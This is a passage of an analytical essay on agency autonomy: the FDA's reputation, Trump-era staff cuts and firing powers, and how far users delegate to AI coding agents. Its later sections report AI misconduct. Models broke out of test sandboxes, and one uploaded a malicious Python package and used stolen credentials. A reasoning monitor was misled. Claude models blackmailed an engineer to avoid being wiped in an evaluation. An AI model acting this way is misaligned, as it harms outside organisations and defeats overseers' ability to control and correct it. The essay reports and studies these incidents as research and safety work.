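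The officers in Punjab had more discretion because their government agreed to give it to them, and the government could have taken it back at any time. Most of the freedom officials had in these studies was likewise granted and could be withdrawn. The studies give fairly good evidence that trusting officials can improve their work, and some evidence that agencies respond to threats to their reputation. They do much less to test the central claim of Carpenter's theory, that politicians leave an agency alone even when they would prefer to overrule it.

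Researchers could test that claim by collecting agency decisions that a legislature had enough votes to reverse and checking members' earlier votes on the same subject. If Carpenter is right, members who had opposed the policy should be less willing to reverse it when the agency has a strong reputation with groups that matter in their districts. Comparing members of the same party in different districts would help to separate the influence of the agency's supporters from that of party loyalty.

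Such a study would still miss the bills that legislators never introduced because they expected to lose, and these may be the clearest cases of deference. Guo's study of the courts avoids this problem, because once a company has sued, a judge has to rule for or against the agency. But Guo could not observe how the judges would have ruled if they had thought less of the FDA.

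## How do agencies lose their autonomy?

An agency can lose its autonomy when it fails publicly, when it loses its supporters in one of the main parties, or when a politician uses formal powers over its staff, budget and leadership. Public failure ruined the Reclamation Service because politicians of every kind could see that the money had gone. When support splits along party lines, politicians in one party no longer risk much by overruling the agency, even if it does its job as well as ever. Politicians can use formal powers against any agency, even a respected one, so its autonomy depends on whether they expect to suffer for using them.

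All of these have affected the FDA since 1992. In 2025 and 2026 President Donald Trump also used formal powers against much of the federal government at once, which is a hard test for Carpenter's theory. If a strong reputation makes politicians defer, agencies that had one should have fared better than the rest.

### The FDA's failures after 1992

The fees drug companies began paying the FDA in 1992 made reviews faster but also gave people a reason to doubt the agency's independence. In a 2007 Harris poll reproduced in Pharma Manufacturing's *Rating the FDA*, 57 percent of adults agreed that company funding would make the FDA less rigorous than it should be, and only 15 percent disagreed. A report from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, noted that activities not funded by fees got a smaller share of the FDA's budget. The agency was especially short of money for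 checking the safety of drugs already on sale.

The FDA's worst failure of the period involved one of those drugs, Merck's arthritis painkiller Vioxx, which it approved in May 1999. In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, and outside scientists urged it to demand more safety tests. It only required Merck to add precautions to the label. Vioxx stayed on the market until 2004, despite mounting evidence that it caused heart attacks and strokes.

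Asterisk's reviewer, who joined the FDA in 2008, writes that the share of Americans who thought the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent by 2006. The two figures probably come from different questions. Harris polls sometimes asked how well the FDA did its job overall and sometimes how well it ensured the safety and efficacy of new prescription drugs. The 36 percent comes from the narrower question, but the 61 percent is very close to the overall rating for 2000 that RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported in 2015.

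| Year | Overall job: top two ratings | Safety and efficacy of new drugs: top two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 62% | – |
| 2004 | 65% | 56% |
| 2006 | – | 36% |
| 2007 | 62% | 45% |
| 2009 | 54% | – |
| 2015 | 57% | – |

The FDA's rating on the narrower question fell by 20 points in two years and then recovered almost half of the loss. Its overall rating was the same in 2007 as in 2000. Vioxx therefore seems to have badly damaged trust in the FDA's work on drugs but done much less harm to its general standing.

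Republicans and Democrats also had similar doubts about the FDA. In a May 2006 poll reported in HispanicAd's *The FDA's reputation with the General Public is under assault*, 82 percent of adults thought that politics rather than medical science influenced the agency's decisions. The share was 77 percent among Republicans and 87 percent among Democrats. In 2015, 58 percent of Republicans and 62 percent of Democrats rated the agency's work positively, a gap of 4 points, compared with 17 points for its parent department.

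Even so, Congress gave the FDA new legal powers after Vioxx, which shows that an agency can keep its autonomy after a serious failure. Congress could send the Reclamation Service's projects to outside reviewers, but legislators who wanted safer drugs had no alternative to the FDA.

Critics later blamed the FDA for its original approval of the painkiller OxyContin and its slow response to the opioid crisis. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, overruled her staff and approved Exondys, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, on limited evidence that it worked. The FDA usually sided with experts, and went against its outside advisers in only 22 percent of votes from 2008 to 2015, according to an analysis cited in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. When it overrode expert opinion to help a group of patients, it risked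 its reputation for technical skill to keep its reputation for compassion.

### A success that split the public

The FDA did much of its work on COVID-19 vaccines very well. It issued guidance early, advised manufacturers often, had reviewers working around the clock, and authorized safe, effective vaccines in record time. It had made mistakes with COVID tests at the start of the pandemic, but the Asterisk reviewer says the greatest damage to its reputation came later, as reactions to the vaccines divided along party lines.

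Other health agencies lost trust too. *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* found that the share of adults with high confidence in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal agency for fighting disease, fell from 82 percent in February 2020 to 56 percent in 2022, and was 60 percent in October 2024. A national average can't show how much of this loss was among Republicans.

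The reviewer disagrees with a New York Times article that blamed the FDA's decline on years of its own missteps, and thinks Americans lost trust in established experts of every kind. The survey partly supports this. From February 2020 to June 2022, confidence fell by 25 percent in the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and by 26 percent in professional medical organizations. Neither decides which vaccines people may use. But confidence in local health departments and in people's own doctors rose between 2022 and 2024, so Americans had not turned against all medical expertise.

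If the reviewer is even partly right, good work is not enough to keep an agency's supporters. Suppose the Food Inspection Office stops an outbreak by closing plants, and the closures infuriate one party's voters. In the model of delegation, the political damage from overruling the office might drop from 6 to 1 for that party's politicians and stay at 6 for the other party's. The office's risk of being overruled would then depend on who had won the last election, even though its inspectors were doing the same work.

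### Staff and leaders in 2025 and 2026

The federal workforce shrank by about a tenth in 2025. *The Trump Administration and the US Federal Government Workforce, One Year in* (Baehler, 2026) gives official figures of 322,000 departures and 102,000 new hires after Trump took office. The government classed only 24,000 of the departures as involuntary. Between 150,000 and 200,000 people accepted an offer to resign in return for several months of paid leave, though many said they had felt threatened with layoffs if they stayed.

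The health agencies lost a larger share of their staff. Between September 2024 and February 2026, the CDC's workforce fell by 26.7 percent and the FDA's by 21.6 percent, according to *The Cost of Cutting American Science* by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that campaigns for a strong civil service. The number of federal food inspectors fell from 1,035 to 473.

Senior career officials left even faster. The Partnership for Public Service's *Expertise replaced* reports that the CDC has lost 42.9 percent of its career senior executives since December 2024, compared with nearly 30 percent across the government, and that 80 percent of its top director posts are vacant. The number of political appointees who do not need Senate approval has grown. The CDC had one such appointee from 2009 to 2018 and now has 12. The NIH had none in most years from 2009 to 2021 and now has seven.

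The top posts have also often been vacant. From January 2025 until early August 2026, the CDC had a Senate-confirmed director for less than a month. The FDA's commissioner resigned in May 2026 and still had no confirmed successor in August.

These changes affected both parts of autonomy as Caughey and colleagues define it. The loss of staff reduced the agencies' capacity to act, and the new appointees made it harder for career officials to form and pursue their own goals. The Partnership reports that political appointees dictated priorities for the CDC's main scientific journal and withheld studies of bird flu and the COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA directed staff scientists to withdraw peer-reviewed studies that had found no significant safety concerns with vaccines. The FDA's conceptual power had rested on other people's belief that its scientists decided what counted as evidence, so such interference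 probably damages that power more than losing staff does.

The administration's appointees arrived saying that the FDA was secretive, neglected the best science and was too close to industry. In November 2025, critics quoted in Axios' *The FDA's self-fulfilling prophecy trap* said the new leaders were themselves undermining trust in the agency with hurried and inconsistent decisions. A health department spokesman replied that no previous FDA had produced so much regulatory innovation so quickly or been as open with the public.

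Cuts can also lead to failures that damage an agency's reputation. The Partnership links staff losses at the CDC to its slow reporting of an outbreak of cyclospora, a food-borne parasite, in the summer of 2026. The cuts had removed nine of the eleven people in the laboratory that identifies parasitic outbreaks, and the delay was the CDC's longest in 15 years. People who hear about the delay but not the cuts may conclude that the agency was never competent.

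### Job protection for career officials

The administration also made it easier to fire some of the career officials who remained. On June 3, 2026, Trump moved about 8,000 posts into a category called Schedule Policy/Career. The category covers officials who influence policy, such as senior analysts and those who draft regulations or help decide who gets federal grants. They can no longer appeal a dismissal, demotion or suspension to the independent Merit Systems Protection Board (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*).

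The government's personnel office had originally expected to move about 50,000 posts. In August 2026 the State Department was looking for more posts to move (Heckman, 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*). Other agencies had begun to advertise jobs that were in the new category or that they planned to move there (Wagner, 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*). Three lawsuits against the policy were still under way in June.

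The administration has created a separate category, Schedule G, for additional political appointees. *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the administration had started to fill these posts by October, although no regulation had yet set up the category. The personnel office said an executive order was sufficient.

If Gailmard and Patty are right, weaker job security should eventually reduce expertise. They assumed that the government could not reward expertise with money, but the June order requires agencies to set aside a special pool of bonuses for the reclassified staff. The bonuses could help preserve expertise if they go to people who know their subject. The main union of federal employees fears that they will go to people who do what the president wants.

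Early signs suggest that the government is finding it harder to recruit. In *Safeguarding the US Federal Government Workforce*, Baehler reports a steep drop in applications for lawyers' jobs at the Justice Department. But the department had also fired prosecutors who worked on cases against Trump, which could have put applicants off even without any change in tenure rules.

### Removing the heads of agencies

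In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. The law let a president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump accused them of none of these. One, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the law was unconstitutional because the commission exercises executive power, which belongs to the president. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to limit the president's power to remove commissioners.

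The president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, is an exception. On the same day, the Court upheld its governors' protection, citing the Reserve's "distinct historical tradition." It also found that the administration had not let the governor Trump wanted to fire argue her case, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports. The three dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

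Presidents could already dismiss the heads of the FDA and the CDC before *Slaughter*, so the case does not explain what happened at either agency. The FDA became powerful even though the law did not protect its head from dismissal. The Interstate Commerce Commission had that protection but accomplished little.

But the ruling changes who benefits when politicians disagree. In the earlier example of an office that answers to two chambers, disagreement between the chambers protected the office's choice of how many visits to make. If the president can fire the head of the office for choosing the wrong number, the same deadlock protects the president's choice. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take powers back from these agencies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a supermajority vote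 before a commission acts, which would give commissioners from the other party a say, though a president could presumably veto that requirement too.

The Court left open how far its reasoning extends to lower-ranking officials. A legal scholar quoted in the ABA Journal found it notable that the majority made no exception for ordinary civil service protections, though other precedents still support them. The administration has already cited the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution to justify firing immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department. In early December 2026, a court allowed one of them to challenge the firing (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

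### The case for presidential control

The administration defends these changes on the grounds that voters can remove a president but not a career official, so an official who blocks a lawful policy and keeps the job makes the election count for less. The June order, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, calls the power to dismiss such officials for misconduct or poor performance "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President." The Supreme Court's majority reasoned similarly, quoting James Madison's 1789 argument that officials should depend on the president and the president on the community.

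The order also claims that the old rules protected bad work. Barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could do so for serious underperformance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that career staff in Trump's first term refused to help with policies they disliked, including new rules on sex discrimination in education. It cites a poll that asked senior officials in Washington what they would do if Trump gave them a lawful order they thought was bad policy. The most common answer was that they would ignore it. The order was hypothetical, so their answers may not match what they do at work.

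The Court's majority also doubted that protecting agencies from the president makes them neutral experts. It thought they often just become more obedient to Congress. Selznick's study of the TVA supports the general point, since the agency's farm program came to serve the colleges and prosperous farmers who protected it.

This is a serious argument, and much of the behavior that Carpenter admires would look like insubordination to this White House. But agencies also answer to Congress, which writes the laws they carry out, and those laws remain in force until Congress changes them. Baehler objects to Trump's order of January 2025, which makes failure to "faithfully implement administration policies" grounds for dismissal, because officials swear an oath to the Constitution and owe their duty to the laws. An official who refuses an order that conflicts with a statute may be the only one involved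 who is serving Congress. In Carpenter's account, the postal officials who defied Theodore Roosevelt were refusing to use their police powers against his political opponents, and few voters would call that refusal a failure of democracy.

The administration says it will keep hiring for the reclassified posts on merit and that its rules forbid loyalty tests and political discrimination. But an employee who thinks a manager has broken those rules has fewer ways to prove it, because the employee cannot appeal to the board.

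### Did better-regarded agencies fare better?

The size of the cuts seems to have depended much more on the president's opinion of an agency than on the public's. Baehler reports that agencies Trump favored lost less than a tenth of their staff. The Department of Homeland Security lost 1 percent, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs 6 percent each, and the Department of Defense 8 percent. Agencies he disliked lost far more. The National Endowment for the Humanities lost 73 percent, and the Agency for International Development, which ran foreign aid, lost 92 percent.

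NASA and the armed forces have many admirers, so these figures don't rule out some benefit from a good reputation. But other well-regarded agencies did badly. The FDA had almost equal support from both parties in 2015 and still lost more than a fifth of its staff. The National Weather Service was one of the six agencies Goodsell chose for their admirable sense of mission, yet some of its offices lacked around 40 percent of their meteorologists. The Geological Survey, which monitors earthquakes and water supplies, had no part in the controversies over Vioxx or the pandemic, but it lost 70.6 percent of its career senior executives.

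Nobody appears to have tested this systematically by comparing agencies' public standing before 2025 with what happened to them afterwards. Such a study would also have to account for agency size and how many of their staff were close to retirement.

Some agencies brought people back when managers discovered that they couldn't do without them. By November 2025, researchers at the Brookings Institution had counted more than 25,000 firings that agencies then tried to undo. The Agriculture Department had accidentally dismissed people managing a bird flu outbreak, and another agency had dismissed staff who oversaw the nuclear arsenal. These mistakes alarmed members of both parties. The Education Department spent $40 million keeping civil rights staff on paid leave, then recalled 200 of them to deal with a growing backlog of complaints.

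In the delegation model's terms, the administration had underestimated s², the loss from acting without the people who understand the work. The rehiring suggests that expertise still gave officials some protection, but mostly where losing it caused trouble within weeks. A laboratory that detects a rare parasite may seem unnecessary until the next outbreak, and by then its scientists will have found other jobs.

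According to Baehler, Congress quietly rejected most of the deep budget cuts the president proposed for the agencies, even though his party controlled both chambers. A bill to restore federal employees' bargaining rights won votes from both parties in the House but stalled in the Senate.

### Why did reputation protect agencies so little?

Perhaps reputation could never protect an agency from a determined president, and earlier presidents had not tried as hard. The speed and breadth of the cuts support this view. If so, Carpenter and others may have credited reputation with some protection that came from tenure rules and from court decisions such as *Humphrey's Executor*. But the view doesn't fit the Post Office's refusal to obey Roosevelt, who was also a determined president, and it doesn't explain why Congress kept funding agencies that Trump wanted to shrink.

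Another possibility is that the agencies' reputations had already worn away. This is plausible for the CDC, which had lost the high confidence of about a fifth of American adults since early 2020. It is less convincing for the FDA, whose overall rating had fallen only modestly by 2015, unless the pandemic caused most of the damage. It is a poor explanation for the Weather Service or the Geological Survey.

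The best explanation is that a reputation protects an agency only from politicians who need the support of the people who believe in it. Pinchot's admirers included ranchers, women's clubs and business organizations, and few members of Congress could risk offending them all. Doctors and scientists objected loudly to the cuts at the health agencies, but Trump had not relied on them to win and could not run for president again. Many members of Congress may have been more protective because they had to face voters in 2026, including people who depended on the threatened programs.

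A weakness of this explanation is that once the president has cut an agency, it is easy to say the agency must have lacked supporters in his party. Evidence from before 2025 would be more persuasive, especially agencies' ratings among Republicans and the positions of groups that Republican politicians listen to. In 2015, Republicans and Democrats rated the FDA about equally. This counts against the explanation if it was still true in 2024, but the case fits if the fight over vaccines had made the parties' ratings diverge by then.

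The formal changes could be easier to reverse than the loss of experience. President Joe Biden revoked Trump's first version of the reclassification order, and Trump reinstated it on the day he returned to office. A future president could revoke it again by signing another order. But experts who left the CDC in 2025 might not come back, and young scientists considering those jobs now know that job protection can change with each election.

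## Do people give AI agents more discretion as trust grows?

People who have used an AI agent for longer tend to let it do more without asking, but trust is only one possible reason. The best evidence comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic that mainly concerns its own agent Claude Code, which writes and runs software. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each step, such as editing a file or running a command, unless they had changed the settings. Users who switched to automatic approval gave it more discretion, and researchers could count these switches.

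### What the usage data show

The study covers late 2025 and early 2026 and draws on millions of interactions. Some came from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Others came from agents that businesses had built on Claude, where the researchers could see only single actions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so Claude classified them.

People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around 10 sessions stopped Claude in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 percent. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

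The longest turns grew too. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by early January that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. But the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds, so the change came from a few very ambitious uses. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

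### Trust, skill, habit or departures

Anthropic thinks the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust." The longest turns also grew smoothly, without jumping when better models came out, which fits the idea that people were slowly learning how much they could leave to the agent. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with earned trust, but staff may have intervened less because there were fewer mistakes to correct.

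Users may also have become more skilled. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude took about five actions per instruction from someone who seemed new to the subject, and about 12 per instruction from someone who seemed expert. An accountant who can say exactly which rules a program must follow can leave the agent alone for longer without trusting it more than a beginner does.

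Another possibility is that dissatisfied users left. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically from the first day and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 quit before their 750th session, the share of users who approve automatically rises from 20 percent to 40 percent without anybody changing their behavior. The users at the far end of Anthropic's chart were unusually active. The chart includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

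Two other findings make this explanation more plausible. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. People also differ greatly in how much autonomy they give an agent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in the autonomy they granted, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1 percent. If cautious people leave more often, their departures could change the average a lot. Following the same users from their first session would show how much this matters.

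The evidence for habit is more direct. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also had an outside company hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

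A person who was still reading the requests should have noticed the dangerous one, even though fifty harmless requests had given them reason to expect another. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful at work. But in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a third of the professionals who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. Nearly as many said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. One interviewee noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring."

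During the February study, manual approval was the default, so people had to choose to turn it off. Some may have done so because they trusted Claude and others because they were tired of clicking. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Under the new system, called auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks any it classifies as dangerous. Any later rise in automatic approval will be weak evidence of trust, because many users will have kept the default.

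### From approving to watching

People who approve more actions automatically also interrupt more often. Someone who approves every step can reject a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. After switching to automatic approval, the same person has to stop the agent while it is working. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them.

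The switch to automatic approval probably doesn't explain the whole increase in interruptions. If all sessions had the same number of turns, it could explain it all only if people interrupted about 1 percent of turns when approving by hand and 21 percent when approving automatically, which is a very large gap. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

More interruptions also don't necessarily mean better supervision. Users interrupted Claude most often to give it missing technical information or correct it (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent came when the user had enough help to carry on alone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, but only 20 percent kept or checked a log of its actions.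 A developer who watches only the finished code may never learn that the agent read a file of passwords while writing it.

People also seem to supervise agents less on harder work. Among businesses using Claude, a human appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes labeled actions as involving a human when none was involved. Checking every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, much as an overloaded principal in Aghion and Tirole's model cannot study every proposal.

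### Who writes the options?

Users still make most of the large decisions. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. But users may sometimes choose from options that Claude wrote. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

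Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority, even if managers keep the formal right to sign off. Some of that authority would belong to the system's developer, because the developer's training limits what the system will recommend. A company using the system can change its instructions but usually can't retrain it.

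Park tested how firmly AI models stick to their recommendations. In one of 20 business decisions, a food factory finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. It can keep producing and monitor the problem, or halt production and look for the source. Park asked each model for its advice 50 times, then added pressure, such as a warning that the company would go bankrupt without immediate savings. Park counted how often the pressure changed a model's majority answer from the cautious option to the other one.

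Before alignment training, which developers use to make a model follow values such as safety and honesty, Meta's Llama model changed its majority answer in 20 of 30 cases. After the training, it did so in 5 of 57. OpenAI's GPT changed its majority answer in 15 of 60 cases and Claude in 1 of 60. When Park asked Llama to rank five groups affected by a business decision, it put shareholders first 69 percent of the time before the training and 28 percent afterwards. It put customers first 8 percent of the time before and 42 percent afterwards.

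These results show that developers' choices strongly influence the advice a company gets, but not that managers follow it. A manager who knows that a model nearly always recommends caution can allow for that, just as legislators can discount the advice of an office whose views they know. Park also used small models and deliberately simple prompts, so the claim that better prompting can't solve the problem goes beyond what the experiment tested.

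Some evidence suggests that people do examine the options they get. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. They seem to use their formal authority over plans but largely give it up over individual steps. Rejecting plans limits the agent's real authority, though a user who rejects one plan may still choose the next from a list the agent wrote.

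### Efficiency and control in government

Comparable usage data for public bodies are scarce, but an experiment in Britain tested how citizens might react if government delegated more to AI. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked 1,198 people to read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. They randomly varied whether officials worked alone or with help from AI, and whether the description mentioned only AI's benefits or also a risk.

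When people read only about the benefits of government using AI, their average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but their sense that they were losing control also rose, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The share who wanted government to use still more AI fell from about 45 percent to 23 percent, perhaps because what they read already described as much AI use as they wanted.

The reaction was much stronger when the description included a risk. Among people who read that government might lose the human skills it would need to stop using AI, 81.6 percent felt a loss of control, compared with 45.4 percent of those who read about human officials. Two other versions, in which AI decisions would be hard to understand or hard to challenge, had similar effects. In all three versions, trust in government was lower than among people who read about human officials, and about two-thirds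 of people wanted less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues call the possible result "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains encourage governments to delegate more, and citizens object later when they notice what they have lost. The experiment can't show that this will happen, because participants read a few paragraphs rather than dealing with an AI tax office for years. But it suggests that a government could win trust for its use of AI and then lose it without the AI performing any worse.

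### Firms in late 2026

By autumn 2026, many organizations had given agents considerable freedom. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70 percent let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49 percent could audit every action. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) described a survey in which many organizations had seen agents go beyond what they were supposed to do. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reported that more than half of British firms said an agent had "gone rogue" in ways that affected their business or customers.

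These surveys give little information about how serious the problems were. In the interviews by Salerno and colleagues, one developer's agent had exceeded its task by creating extra files and editing a project's description, which is a minor problem. A single survey also can't show whether firms were giving agents more freedom than before. But the surveys do suggest that a firm may let its agents act alone even if they have made mistakes or the firm lacks a full record of what they have done.

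### Did the summer's incidents reduce trust?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during tests. The company later found a fourth incident.

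The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its September assessment, Anthropic blamed a reckless determination to finish the task and biased reasoning about whether the systems were real. It found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

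Anthropic gave its models less freedom in testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused some cybersecurity tests and the riskier parts of its training, then resumed most of this work with stricter isolation and software that can stop a model in the middle of an action. It also asked outside testers to check that the test environment is sealed before each evaluation and to tell the model explicitly what it may not do. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that OpenAI also planned to improve security around such models.

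But Anthropic made it easier for customers to delegate. On August 7, just over a week after disclosing the incidents, it announced auto mode as the default, and in October it said it would extend the change to most Claude apps. This is easier to reconcile with the incidents because auto mode replaces a human check with an automated classifier. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic says the classifier would have stopped two of the first three incidents, and that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

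Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and some of its evidence is weaker than the experiment. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. Automated checks can also fail. Anthropic found that a different kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

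Some customers became more cautious. In September, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that fear of rogue agents was leading firms to limit the agents' autonomy. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) described security chiefs adding controls to agents with too many permissions. In October, executives quoted in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) said businesses could no longer rely on the safeguards AI companies build in, though they accepted that the incidents might not apply directly to firms that don't test advanced cybersecurity models.

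None of these reports measures whether customers' agents had less latitude after July than before. A survey by Wu and colleagues in August and September gives little sign that bad news makes individual developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about problems probably doesn't cause carelessness, since people who rely heavily on agents may both hear about more problems and check less. The question covered any such problem, including passwords left in code, not just the July incidents.

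When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers included clear limits, a way to see what the agent was doing or a way to undo it. This suggests that firms may respond to a failure by adding controls so they can keep delegating, rather than taking the work back.

### Discretion without deference

Almost everything these studies describe is discretion in the sense used for government agencies. A Claude Code user who turns on automatic approval can turn it off with a couple of keystrokes. Among the business agents in the February study, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible. The users who interrupt 9 percent of turns are overruling or redirecting the agent, and they lose almost nothing by doing so.

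Deference would require a manager to dislike what an agent was doing, be able to stop it, and let it continue anyway because customers or colleagues would object to stopping it. The 97 percent approval rate isn't evidence of this, because it doesn't measure what users would have preferred, and someone who approves a command without reading it has no preference to set aside. In the July incidents, the models did things that Anthropic didn't want, which is closer to a conflict. But Anthropic paused tests and tightened its controls, and there is no sign that anyone's support for the models made it hesitate.

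## Would capable AI agents meet the conditions that made agencies autonomous?

Today's AI agents meet Carpenter's three conditions only in part. They mostly have the goals their developers tried to give them, a rival's model can usually do the same work, and the groups that would defend a particular model are small. Whether they meet the second condition is most likely to change, because people could come to depend on AI as a whole even if they can still replace any one model. The companies that make the models already resemble autonomous agencies more than the models do.

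### Training as socialization

The Forest Service hired foresters who already had opinions and trained them until most wanted what the agency's leaders wanted. An AI model also absorbs a great deal before its developer trains it to behave in a particular way. It first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, including stories about treacherous machines.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how this second stage can fail. In one test, set in a fictional company, a model reads emails showing that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. The researchers concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, and that in an unfamiliar setting, where a model could act through email and other tools, it behaved as the text from its earlier training suggested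 an AI would.

The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down similar temptations. Its rate of misconduct, averaged over three kinds of test, fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also gave good ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3 percent. In the most efficient examples, the AI faced no temptation itself but advised a user who described an ethical dilemma. These worked as well as the best of the other training, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice was crucial, and misconduct rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's principles.

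This is in one respect better evidence about socialization than Kaufman's, because he could not have trained two groups of rangers differently and compared them. It suggests that a model handles new situations better if it has learned the reasons for a rule as well as the rule. The researchers admit they don't fully understand why some of their methods worked.

Anthropic was also trying to teach Claude to accept correction, which agencies seldom teach their staff. Rangers learned loyalty to the Service, and Selznick's institutions came to value their own survival. After the advice training, a model facing the same engineer noted that the company's new leaders had different priorities and concluded, "That's their right." If training like this works, the model doesn't meet Carpenter's first condition, because its goals include accepting correction.

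#### Where the training doesn't reach

Such training works only some of the time. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior in some settings but not others. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people after Anthropic trained it on scenarios much like the blackmail test. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

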